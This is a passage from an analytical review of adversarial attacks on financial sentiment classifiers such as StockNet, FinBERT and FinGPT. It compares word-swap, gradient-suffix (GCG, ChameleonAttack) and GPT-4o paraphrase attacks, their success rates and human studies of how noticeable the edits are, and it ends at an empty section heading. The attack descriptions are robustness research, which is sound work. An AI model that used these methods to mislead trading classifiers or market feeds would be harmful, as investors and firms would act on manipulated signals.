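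The paper gives no margins of error, but a rough calculation, which does not come from the paper, shows their likely size. If the models forecast about 60% of the 1,408 test instances correctly, each success rate rests on about *n* = 845 attacks. The 95% margin for the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ is then about

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*).

For replacement attacks, this gives:

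| Victim | JO's lead over AGO | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| StockNet | 5.0 points | ± 3.3 |
| FinGRU | 2.3 points | ± 3.4 |
| FinLSTM | −3.2 points | ± 3.7 |

Only the StockNet difference exceeds its margin. By the same method, both solvers beat random replacement by more than chance would explain on all three models, and the differences between the solvers for deletion are well within the margin.

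The calculation treats the two sets of attacks as independent, but both solvers attacked the same forecasts. If they mostly succeeded on the same ones, the true margins of error are narrower. But forecasts for the same share on neighbouring days use overlapping tweets and prices, so 845 attacks contain less information than 845 unrelated ones would.

### What the attack does to a forecaster's accuracy

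An ASR of 16.8% matters because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the best forecasters are right only about 60% of the time. If an attacker overturned 16.8% of such a model's correct forecasts and left its wrong ones alone, its accuracy would fall from 60% to about 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

A real attacker couldn't target only the correct forecasts, because nobody knows today which forecasts for tomorrow are right. The attacker would have to attack every forecast, and when there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong forecast makes it right. If the attack overturned 16.8% of right and wrong forecasts alike, accuracy would be 0.60 × 0.832 + 0.40 × 0.168, or about 57%. With sentiment, the attacker can tell which predictions are correct by reading the headline and seeing whether the news is good.

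### Larger budgets and replaced tweets

JO's success rate against StockNet rose only slightly when the attack could alter more tweets and words, and it soon levelled off. Xie and colleagues therefore consider one word in one tweet the most efficient budget.

The levelling off has two possible explanations. StockNet's remaining forecasts may be hard to overturn by changing only a handful of words, perhaps because prices and genuine tweets support them strongly. Alternatively, JO may miss successful combinations, since a larger budget also makes the search harder. The solver's quick convergence doesn't rule out either explanation, because a search can also converge quickly on a poor solution. Testing every pair of words on a sample of days would show which explanation is right.

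Whether the genuine tweet stayed in the input mattered much more. Against StockNet, the manipulation attack, which replaces the genuine tweet, did far better than the concatenation attack, which keeps it. Xie and colleagues say the manipulation attack's success rate is in the same range as those of leading attacks on other text classifiers, and concede that their concatenation attack falls short of that range.

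They conclude that attacks do not transfer between the two settings. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because it compares success rates without testing whether the same altered tweet works in both. A simpler explanation is that concatenation leaves all the original evidence in place, so the altered tweet has to outweigh it. The manipulation result is more relevant to FinBERT, which labels one text at a time.

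### ChameleonAttack and its rivals on FinBERT

Liu and colleagues report average success rates against FinBERT on Financial PhraseBank of 7.0% for TextFooler, 75.4% for GCG and 92.5% for their own ChameleonAttack. The 93.4% in the paper's abstract is the highest single result in its main table, for positive posts in the Twitter dataset. ChameleonAttack's other success rates against FinBERT range from 91.3% to 93.3%.

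GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) was originally designed to defeat chatbots' safety training. It uses gradients to shortlist tokens for a suffix, tests some of them on the model and keeps the best, so it is both greedy and gradient-based. Liu and colleagues also tested three related methods. The ranges below cover FinBERT's results for positive, negative and neutral sentences in Financial PhraseBank.

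| Attack | How it chooses its text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | greedy word swaps | 6.1–7.5% |
| AutoPrompt | gradients pick trigger tokens | 16.8–17.7% |
| GCG | gradients shortlist suffix tokens | 73.2–75.4% |
| Momentum | GCG with gradients averaged over steps | 78.9–81.4% |
| AmpleGCG | a trained model writes suffixes | 82.1–84.7% |
| ChameleonAttack | gradients on blended tokens, then rewriting | 91.7–93.3% |

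The gap between TextFooler's 7.0% and ChameleonAttack's 92.5% reflects ChameleonAttack's much looser constraints as well as its search method, so it doesn't by itself show that gradient search is better. TextFooler can only swap words for near-synonyms, under limits on how far the meaning may drift. ChameleonAttack keeps the sentence and appends new text, which need not match the original's meaning. An added clause about falling demand, for instance, would give a classifier a good reason to change its label.

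The table suggests that using gradients does not by itself make an attack more successful. AutoPrompt uses them and succeeded on only about 17% of sentences. AmpleGCG, which beat GCG, uses a model trained to generate suffixes, so it needs no gradients from the victim model during the attack.

Liu and colleagues ran a better test, in which they kept the suffix and changed only the search. Replacing gradients with random search cut ChameleonAttack's success rate from 92.5% to 12.3%. So gradients, or at least some form of guidance, matter a great deal for finding a suffix, because the vocabulary is so large that random guessing covers almost none of the options. But random search is a weak baseline, and its success rate depends on the number of guesses allowed. A greedy search that tested suffix tokens on FinBERT and kept the best would have been a fairer comparison. The result also has little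 bearing on word swaps with eight candidates each, where an attacker can test every option.

The raw suffixes succeeded 93.1% of the time, and rewriting them as fluent text with the second language model barely lowered that rate.

The models also rank differently under different attacks. On Financial PhraseBank, TextFooler succeeded most often against RoBERTa, at 12.3–13.6%, and least often against FinBERT. GCG succeeded least often against RoBERTa, at 58.1–60.4%, and its success rate was about 15 points higher against FinBERT. A firm that chose FinBERT because it best resisted TextFooler would have picked one of the two models most vulnerable to GCG. Chen and colleagues found similar unevenness across eight kinds of alteration to general text, and argue that no single attack can measure how robust a model is.

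### Why did TextFooler score only 7%?

TextFooler succeeded far less often against FinBERT (7.0%) than in other tests. Its success rate was 87% on short film reviews, and *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) reports that TextFooler-style greedy attacks reduced accuracy to 13.6% on IMDb film reviews, 6.6% on Yelp reviews and 12.5% on news items. Li and colleagues report that BERT-Attack reduced the average accuracy of the models it attacked to below 10%.

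Several possible explanations don't account for the low success rate. Dividing by the whole dataset instead of the correctly classified sentences lowers the rate only a little. Even if FinBERT got only 80% of the sentences right, correcting for this would raise the rate from 7.0% to just 8.8%. Having fewer words to change in short texts doesn't explain it either, because TextFooler reached 87% on film reviews that average only 20 words. FinBERT's financial training doesn't explain much, because Liu and colleagues found a rate of only 9.3–10.4% for ordinary BERT on the same sentences.

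Financial sentences might be harder to attack than reviews because many of their words are names and figures. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, attacked a sentiment classifier built on DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, using 159 test sentences from Financial PhraseBank. Their version of TextFooler succeeded on 50.9% of them. The same attack succeeded on 67.7% of film reviews, though against a different classifier. Financial text may therefore lower the success rate somewhat, but not to 7%.

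The success rate also depends on the attack's settings. Yoo and colleagues raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.7, TextFooler's usual setting, to 0.9 and added a strict check on the whole sentence. The same kind of search then succeeded on only 17.0% of short film reviews.

| Test of a TextFooler-type search | Victim | Texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | BERT | short film reviews | 87% |
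| Roth and colleagues | DistilRoBERTa | Financial PhraseBank | 50.9% |
| Yoo and colleagues | BERT | short film reviews | 17.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | RoBERTa | Financial PhraseBank | 12.3–13.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | FinBERT | Financial PhraseBank | 7.0% |

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) explains why the threshold has such a large effect. In the counter-fitted embeddings that TextFooler uses, the average word has only 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Many words have none, so the attack cannot change them.

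Strict settings are therefore the most likely cause of the 7.0%, but this is an inference, because Liu and colleagues report TextFooler's results but not its thresholds. Roth and colleagues already required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 and used separate models to reject contradictions and bad grammar, so the settings behind the 7.0% would have to be even stricter, or the success condition different. For example, ChameleonAttack aims for a particular wrong output. If Liu and colleagues also required TextFooler to produce a particular wrong label, they would have rejected some attacks that other studies count as successes.

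The 7.0% is therefore weak evidence that FinBERT resists word swaps. The 50.9% is a more plausible starting estimate for a greedy attack on short financial sentences, but it comes from a different model and an attack that wasn't limited to changing one or two words.

### Searches compared on equal terms

A fair comparison uses the same texts, candidate words and filters for every search, as Yoo and colleagues did in 2020. They tested beam and swarm search, and also tested using gradients to decide which words to change first. In each case, the attack then chose the replacement by testing the candidates on the model.

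| Texts and candidates | Deletion ranking | Gradient ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, WordNet | 54.0% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Short film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| Yelp reviews, WordNet | 54.3% | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Yelp reviews, HowNet | 91.9% | 77.6% | 72.3% |

With WordNet synonyms, ranking words by gradient did no better than ordering them at random. On the short reviews it fell 0.6 points short of deletion, a difference of three texts out of 500. With HowNet, gradient ranking did slightly better than deletion on short reviews and much worse on long ones. Removing or masking words ranked them at least as well as gradients did in 12 of the 15 combinations of model, texts and candidates.

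On the short reviews with WordNet, gradient ranking took 24 queries per successful attack, compared with 40 for deletion ranking, but random order also took 24. Three years later, Chen and colleagues similarly found no advantage in using gradients to rank words in pilot experiments, and left them out of their main tests.

These comparisons concern only the order in which the attacks replace words. Berger and colleagues used an estimated gradient to choose the replacement. Their attack doesn't need access to the model's parameters. It tries a sample of a word's neighbours, measures how much each one hurts the prediction, and averages their directions in the embedding space to estimate which direction hurts it most. It then moves in that direction and picks the nearest real word. They compared it with other searches on short film reviews, once with the tight filters of Yoo and colleagues and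 once with no filters on a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

| Search | Success, tight filters | Success, no filters | Words changed, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 17.0% | 99.8% | 16.4% |
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 100% | 9.2% |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% | 100% | 8.9% |
| Estimated gradient | 20.4% | 97.9% | 17.8% |
| Random choice, one pass | 11.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% |
| Random choice, repeated | 17.3% | 98.7% | 37.5% |

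With tight filters, the estimated gradient did about as well as full greedy search, and repeated random choice matched greedy search with a ranking, because there were few acceptable neighbours to choose from. Words with at least one had only 2.63 on average. With no filters, almost every search succeeded on almost every text. The success rate therefore can't show which searches are better in either case.

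The search methods differ in how many words they need to change. Without filters, random choice had to change 37.5% of the words to match what full greedy search achieved by changing 9.2%. For an attacker who can change only one or two words of a headline, this difference matters more than the overall success rate, because a search that needs fewer changes will succeed more often within that limit.

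Berger and colleagues conclude that the filters in such tests are too strict for useful research on search methods. That is a reasonable concern when comparing searches, but anyone assessing whether FinBERT is safe should be more cautious about relaxing the filters. They are there to preserve the text's meaning, and a high success rate without them may come mostly from edits that change it.

A better search can also use fewer queries without succeeding more often. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* changed how a greedy attack ranks words and picks synonyms, and otherwise kept TextFooler's settings. On IMDb reviews, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell only from 13.6% to 13.4%, while the average number of queries fell from 1,134 to 404.

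Roth and colleagues ran the newest of these controlled comparisons, and the only one on financial text. They applied the same filters to every attack on the 159 sentences from Financial PhraseBank. The attacks drew candidate words from either counter-fitted embeddings or a masked language model.

| Candidates per word | Search | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from embeddings | greedy, ranked by deletion | 50.9% | 72 |
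| 50 from embeddings | genetic | 76.1% | 860 |
| 50 from a language model | greedy, ranked by deletion | 60.4% | 76 |
| 50 from a language model | beam of ten | 75.5% | 697 |
| 25 from a language model | beam of five | 69.2% | 290 |
| 25 from a language model | genetic | 69.2% | 463 |
| 25 from a language model, with insertions and deletions | beam of five | 91.2% | 1,331 |

The more thorough searches beat ranked greedy search by 15 to 25 points here. With only 159 sentences, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Beam search and genetic search did equally well when they had the same candidates.

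None of these attacks used gradients, so the study cannot show whether a gradient-based search would have done even better. It does show that the permitted edits matter as much as the search method. Letting the beam search insert and delete words, as well as replace them, raised its success rate by 22 points.

The success rates overstate how often the attacks fooled the classifier, because some altered sentences no longer had their original sentiment. Three of the researchers rated altered versions of 41 of the sentences without knowing which method had produced them. For the attack with the 91.2% success rate, they judged that only half of the altered sentences had kept their original sentiment.

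## Would a reader notice the changed words?

Researchers who call a word substitution "imperceptible" may mean that the text keeps its meaning, that it reads naturally, or that nobody would suspect tampering. An edit can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Changing "profit rose" to "profit fell" reads naturally and arouses no suspicion, but it reverses the meaning. Changing "profit increased" to "profit went up loads" keeps the meaning and would seem normal in a text message, but it would look suspicious in a company filing. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore test meaning, grammar and suspicion separately in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

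If the changed words alter the text's meaning, a classifier that changes its label may be right, in which case the attack has not exposed an error. Whether the text reads naturally or arouses suspicion affects whether the attacker gets caught.

### Why "profit rose" and "profit fell" look similar to a program

The cosine similarity between sentence embeddings changes little when an attacker replaces one word, and a simplified model shows why. Suppose a program represents a sentence of 12 different words by adding up their vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. An attacker swaps one word for another. If the two words have a similarity of *c*, and the new word is unrelated to the other 11, the similarity between the sentences is

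(11 + *c*) / 12.

"Rose" and "fell" occur in similar contexts, so *c* might be 0.7, which gives a score of 0.975. Even if their vectors pointed in opposite directions (*c* = −1), the score would be 0.83, enough to pass BAE's minimum of 0.8. A faithful rewording that kept only four of the 12 words could score as little as 0.33.

Real sentence encoders do more than add up words, but they often show the same pattern. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a similarity of 0.96, when the software required only 0.60. The software passed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. It was especially bad at ranking rewrites that changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should", and both kinds of change matter in financial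 text. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces part of the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on shared topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic but contradict each other.

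Better encoders help tell paraphrases from reversals. When Frias compared the two at equal word overlap, the two best of nine encoder set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79–90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, no single cut-off worked well across texts with different amounts of overlap, and the test had only ten pairs of each kind per task.

Requiring a minimum similarity between each word and its replacement catches some reversals of meaning that a sentence score misses. Chiang and Lee tested how well counter-fitted word embeddings separate true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The embeddings scored 0.98 when the other words were antonyms but only 0.63 when they were synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. This requirement would probably block "fell" as a replacement for "rose" but let through many wrong-sense synonyms.

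### What the other automatic measures miss

The share of words changed is the simplest measure. Chen and colleagues compared it with grammar errors, sentence similarity and perplexity, and found that it best predicted whether people judged an altered text to be valid. It is useful for comparing an attack that changes 5% of the words with one that changes 40%, but it is the same for every one-word edit to a given text. In a 15-word tweet, replacing "reports" with "says" and deleting "not" both change 6.7% of the words.

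Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ)),

where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to word *i* after reading the words before it. If a substitution makes one word 1,000 times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the perplexity of a 12-word headline rises by 78%, but that of a 150-word article rises by only 5%. Swapping "rose" for "fell" barely changes it, because both words are likely in that position. A perplexity limit can also reject harmless text. Chen and colleagues give the example of a review containing "chancs" and "takke", which any reader would understand.

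Grammar checkers miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, had found no mistakes, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. A grammar checker also isn't designed to flag a grammatical sentence with the wrong meaning.

Language models can rate naturalness, but the rating depends on the instructions. *SilentStriker* (2025), a study of attacks on language models themselves, told the rating model to be "as generous as possible" and to ignore whether the content made sense. Under its rules, text with clear errors or even no meaning could score 60 to 80 out of 100. Such scores are not comparable with those given under stricter instructions.

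### The altered tweets and ChameleonAttack

Xie and colleagues describe their altered tweets as semantically similar to the originals and "very likely to fool human sanity checks". The paper supports this claim with no human evaluation, only the fact that the replacement words came from sets of near neighbours in GloVe. It prints ten altered tweets, which allow a rough check, and seven of them show the range in how noticeable the changes are.

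| Original | Altered | Effect on a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Latest information on #stocks" | "Latest discovery on #stocks" | awkward, but roughly the same message |
| "Mover and Shakers" | "Shoulder and Shakers" | the idiom is lost, but the list of winners and losers remains |
| "you might want to buy" | "you might confirm to buy" | bad grammar, but still a suggestion to buy |
| "seems unlikely at moment" | "seems unlikely at playday" | the doubt remains, but the time reference becomes nonsense |
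| "Stock Alert Service" | "Stock preserving Service" | the advertised service changes |
| "breakout time" | "appealing time" | a trading term for a sharp move out of a price range becomes vague praise |
| "Top Buy Stocks" | "Top unsettled Stocks" | the recommendation disappears |

None of the ten replacements is a synonym of the original word in its context. The general meaning is often still clear because the share tickers and the rest of the tweet are unchanged. The claim of similar meaning is partly right for some tweets and wrong for others, such as "Top unsettled Stocks". Nearly all of the altered tweets read unnaturally. Researchers seldom choose their worst results as examples, so the unpublished tweets are unlikely to be much better.

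It is harder to judge whether anyone would suspect an attack. Two of the original tweets also contain apparent typos, "migh" and "Mover", where the writer presumably meant "might" and "Movers". A reader could take "playday" for a careless post or a bad translation. But the attack uses quote tweets, which Twitter displays together with the original, so anyone who looked could compare "moment" with "playday" directly.

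ChameleonAttack, which appends text to a financial sentence, has better scores. Liu and colleagues report that its suffixes score 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness and 0.85 for similarity after its second language model rewrites them, compared with 1.3 and 0.25 before.

However, a language model gave the naturalness ratings, so they only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the attack is "imperceptible to human evaluators". The paper lists the subjectivity of judging meaning and naturalness among its limitations. The rewritten text scored 3.9 for naturalness even when random search replaced the gradient search. The rating may therefore reflect the fluency of the rewriting model more than whether the added text belongs in the report.

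The similarity of 0.85 is also hard to interpret. The attack leaves the original sentence in place, so if the comparison covers the whole text, the unchanged sentence raises the score. If it covers only the addition, the score may show little more than that the addition is on the same topic.

### What human readers found

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier and collected ten judgements of each from paid online workers. The workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Morris and colleagues propose a minimum score of 4, meaning "agree".

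In the paper that introduced the genetic attack, people had found the attack's examples similar to the originals. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. Sentence embeddings also tend to score such pairs as similar.

In a separate test, workers saw original and altered film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They identified 57% of TextFooler's altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals.

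Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They recruited 378 adults and tested nine word-substitution attacks on film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals in random order, labelled each one's sentiment, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants then tried to find the changed words in four more altered texts, knowing how many words had changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals.

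Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.4% of them. They gave the correct sentiment label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. The attacks differed widely, as these five show:

| Attack | Correct sentiment label | Suspected as altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
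| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Swarm search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

BAE aroused the least suspicion of the five attacks, so it would rank first in an evaluation that measured only suspicion, but it did the most damage to the meaning. Readers of its texts chose the correct label only slightly more than half the time. This is consistent with BAE's use of BERT's predictions for a hidden word, which favour fluency over meaning.

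TextFooler's altered texts conveyed the original sentiment almost as well as the originals did. That result may not hold for financial text. A review often expresses its opinion in several places, so its sentiment can stay clear after a few bad substitutions, whereas the sentiment of a headline may depend on one verb.

The overall suspicion rate of 60.3% probably overstates how often readers would suspect a text with one changed word. Suspicion rose with the share of words changed, and the researchers spread the texts evenly over levels of change, up to 40% of the words for most attacks. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

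The study reports that participants suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammar errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. But the analysis may have reversed the answers, because the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the answers were reversed, grammar errors did make participants more suspicious. A separate question, asked with both the original and altered texts on screen, avoids this problem. Participants said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

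Other evaluations found more problems with the attacks. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that altered texts often read unnaturally and no longer fit their original label. Annotators hired by Chen and colleagues judged only 20.0% of the texts from a synonym-based attack to be valid, and 25.5% of those from an attack that used a language model's predictions. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, an attack scored well on automatic measures but did far worse with human judges, who found that 7% of its texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of the judged texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have forced larger changes.

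Recent attacks use language models to write more fluent text. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) present two such attacks in *From Insight to Exploit* and describe the results as natural-looking and similar in meaning. Fluency probably reduces suspicion, but it doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), people rated altered abstracts of research papers. PAIR, an older attack that also uses a language model to write its text, got moderate ratings for naturalness but failed to preserve the meaning. Older word swaps can be just as fluent. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) prints an example in which BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery".

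### How far success falls under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find minimum similarity scores that would preserve meaning. On average, raters agreed that a substitution was acceptable when the two words had a similarity of at least 0.9 and the two sentences at least 0.98. The researchers added these minimums and a grammar check to TextFooler, left its search unchanged, and attacked BERT again.

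| Texts | Success, usual limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, usual limits | Meaning rating, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On two other language tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%. Workers' accuracy at telling altered short reviews from the originals also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

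The limit on word similarity blocked more attacks than the sentence limit or the grammar check. On the short reviews, removing it raised the attack success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence limit raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 11.6%.

Some of the remaining successful attacks produce poor English. In one example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" made BERT label a negative review positive. Chiang and Lee found that strict attacks often make this kind of edit, because another form of the same word usually has a higher similarity score than a true synonym. Many of the new forms are ungrammatical, and LanguageTool misses them.

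The strict limits may also exclude good replacements, such as "climbed" for "rose", because many words have no neighbour at 0.9. The success rates of 5–15% are therefore only rough estimates of how often a careful attacker would succeed. Still, they show that most of the original 85–95% depended on edits that people would not clearly accept as keeping the meaning.

### Does it matter if only a machine reads the feed?

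A trading system may act before anyone reads the text. Cioboata and Bildea describe systems that turn news into buy or sell signals within milliseconds, with minimal human oversight. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that human judgement is less essential for attacks on systems that neither involve nor affect people. Chen and colleagues deliberately omit imperceptibility from their requirements for testing robustness.

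This is a good reply to objections about naturalness and suspicion, at least for a single fast attack. If the system has already traded on "playday", it matters little that a person would have noticed the odd word a minute later. The reply is weaker for an attack that needs a new tweet every day, because other users see the same posts and can report the account. It hardly applies to a company that words its own press release to get a better score from a classifier, since journalists, investors and regulators will read the release too. A trading firm can also reject odd text automatically, for example with a perplexity filter.

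An adversarial edit must still preserve the text's meaning, even if no person is watching. If an edit removes a tweet's recommendation, a sentiment classifier is right to change its label. The firm may still lose money, but that would be because a false text got into its feed. A more robust classifier would not solve that problem, though checking the source might.

### A sound test for financial text

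Roth and colleagues used researchers from their own study as raters in the human check. A stronger test would recruit outsiders who read financial news for work. Language skill also matters. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers with professional English detected altered texts better than both native speakers and readers with limited English.

The texts should be headlines, tweets and sentences from company announcements, with one or two words changed. Three kinds of control would help: untouched originals, edits chosen at random from the same candidate words, and careful rewordings by a financial journalist. The random edits would show how much damage comes from the candidate list and how much from the search. The journalist's versions would show how often readers object to any change at all.

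One group of readers would see a single version of each text, without knowing whether it was altered, and answer three questions:

- Is this good, bad or neutral news for the company?
- Is it unnatural, partly natural, or fully natural for a professional financial source?
- Did a person write it, or did a computer alter it?

The naturalness question adapts a three-level scale that *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* used to rate whether a text was appropriate as academic writing. The sentiment answers for the changed text should be compared with other readers' answers for the original, since people sometimes disagree with a dataset's label even for unchanged text.

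A second group would see both versions and say whether the edit had changed the company, a figure, the direction of a movement, the period or the degree of certainty. These questions are better than asking readers to rate similarity, because a reader might rate "profit rose" and "profit fell" as very similar but could hardly miss that the direction had changed.

Each text needs several readers because readers often disagree. In the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five of the ten judges, on average, chose the most common rating for a text. The number of texts also matters, because a result near 60% from 200 altered texts would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

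The final score should count the texts that pass every relevant check, because separate averages don't show whether the same texts pass them all. Suppose an attack changes FinBERT's label on 100 of 200 correctly classified sentences. Readers judge that 50 of those 100 keep their sentiment and facts, and most readers suspect nothing in 30 of the 50. The usual success rate is 50%, but it falls to 25% if the text must keep its meaning and to 15% if it must also get past a human reader. The 25% figure is the appropriate one for a feed that only a machine reads.

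## Which financial wordings mislead the classifiers, and why?

A sentiment classifier is over-sensitive if its label changes when a rewording leaves the news the same, and under-sensitive if its label stays the same when a rewording reverses the news. Replacing "the loss narrowed" with "the loss fell" tests for over-sensitivity, and replacing "profit rose" with "costs rose" tests for under-sensitivity. Researchers have found both mistakes in FinBERT. Both often involve the same few verbs of direction, such as "rose" and "fell", and the same few nouns that determine whether a rise is good news, such as "profit" and "loss".

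### Word lists

A word list is the easiest classifier to mislead because it scores each word separately. "The company made a loss of EUR 3m" contains "loss", which Loughran and McDonald list as negative. "The company ended the year EUR 3m in the red" means the same but contains no listed word, so the classifier doesn't label it negative.

Leippold automated this kind of rewording with GPT-3, an early large language model. On negative sentences from Financial PhraseBank, the rewordings misled keyword scoring almost 99% of the time. Researchers value word lists because they are transparent, but that transparency also helps attackers.

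Classifiers that use context, such as BERT, remained robust in the same study. But Leippold aimed the attacks at keyword scoring, which is an easier test for BERT than wording chosen to mislead it. The result therefore shows only that leaving out the listed words is not enough to mislead BERT.

Word lists also make mistakes without an attack. Mavillonio and colleagues name three common causes: context, negation, and phrases in which a negative word reports good news. They had 444 people rate 588 financial news articles, and found that measures built on FinBERT agreed with the ratings better than word-list measures did. That is a good reason to prefer FinBERT for ordinary news, but it is little evidence of how well FinBERT handles text worded to mislead it.

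### Paraphrases chosen to mislead FinBERT

Leippold and Turetken tried such wording on FinBERT and FinGPT in a 2024 working paper, which the *Journal of Banking & Finance* published in 2026. According to tommijohnsen, who reviewed the published version, the attack works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts.
2. The attack measures how similar each paraphrase is to the original, once with GPT-4o's representations and once with those of the target model.
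3. It ranks the paraphrases by the ratio of the two similarities and tries at most the top three.
4. GPT-4o checks that a paraphrase has kept the original sentiment before the attack accepts it.

For an original sentence *x* and a paraphrase *x*′, the ratio is

*R*(*x*′) = similarity of *x* and *x*′ for GPT-4o / similarity of *x* and *x*′ for the target model.

A high ratio is supposed to identify a paraphrase that means the same as the original but has a very different representation inside the target model. These invented figures show how the ranking works:

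| Paraphrase | Similarity for GPT-4o | Similarity for FinBERT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

The attacker wants paraphrase B, but C has the highest ratio, even though its low similarity for GPT-4o suggests that its meaning may have changed. The sentiment check in step 4 should catch such cases, but GPT-4o does that check too. The same model therefore writes the paraphrases, measures their similarity and approves them. If it misunderstands a financial phrase, later steps are unlikely to correct the mistake.

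The review reports these results:

| Measure | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Financial PhraseBank before the attack | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on Financial PhraseBank after the attack | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Flip rate, Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Flip rate, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| Flip rate, SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

On Financial PhraseBank, FinBERT got only 2.8% of the original sentences wrong, so nearly all the labels that changed must have been correct before the attack. If the accuracy and flip rates cover the same sentences, the usual attack success rate, which counts only texts the model first got right, was between 27% and 30% for FinBERT and about 21% for FinGPT.

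The flip rate exaggerates the damage more on less familiar text. klementoninvesting reports that the attack typically changed about 40% of FinGPT's labels and cut its accuracy by about 20%, averaged over the three datasets. If the accuracy drop is 20 percentage points, at least a quarter of the changed labels were already wrong.

The two models also make different errors under attack. FinBERT's labels change between positive and neutral in both directions, and tommijohnsen reports that over 20% change from positive to negative on Financial PhraseBank. FinGPT's labels mostly change from positive to neutral, as happened to 35% of its positive predictions on the Twitter dataset and 36% on SEntFiN. Its changes from positive to negative stayed below 11% on all three datasets. The review suggests that FinGPT's broader training makes it default to "neutral" when the usual cues are missing.

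A flip rate treats all these changes alike, whereas mean absolute error can weight them by size. If negative, neutral and positive count as −1, 0 and 1, a change from positive to neutral is an error of 1 and a change from positive to negative is an error of 2. For an earlier version of the attack, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*, a master's thesis by Can Türetken (2024), reports a mean absolute error of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. The thesis also points out that the attack needs no correct labels, so an attacker can use it on fresh, unlabelled news.

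For klementoninvesting, the main lesson is that a journalist at Bloomberg or the *Financial Times*, or one of the language models that now write news summaries, might choose a wording that changes the label by accident. This is a reasonable worry, but the flip rates in the table overstate it, because a journalist writes one version of a sentence rather than searching 25 for the one most likely to change FinBERT's label.

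### Missing direction words, falling losses and trigger words

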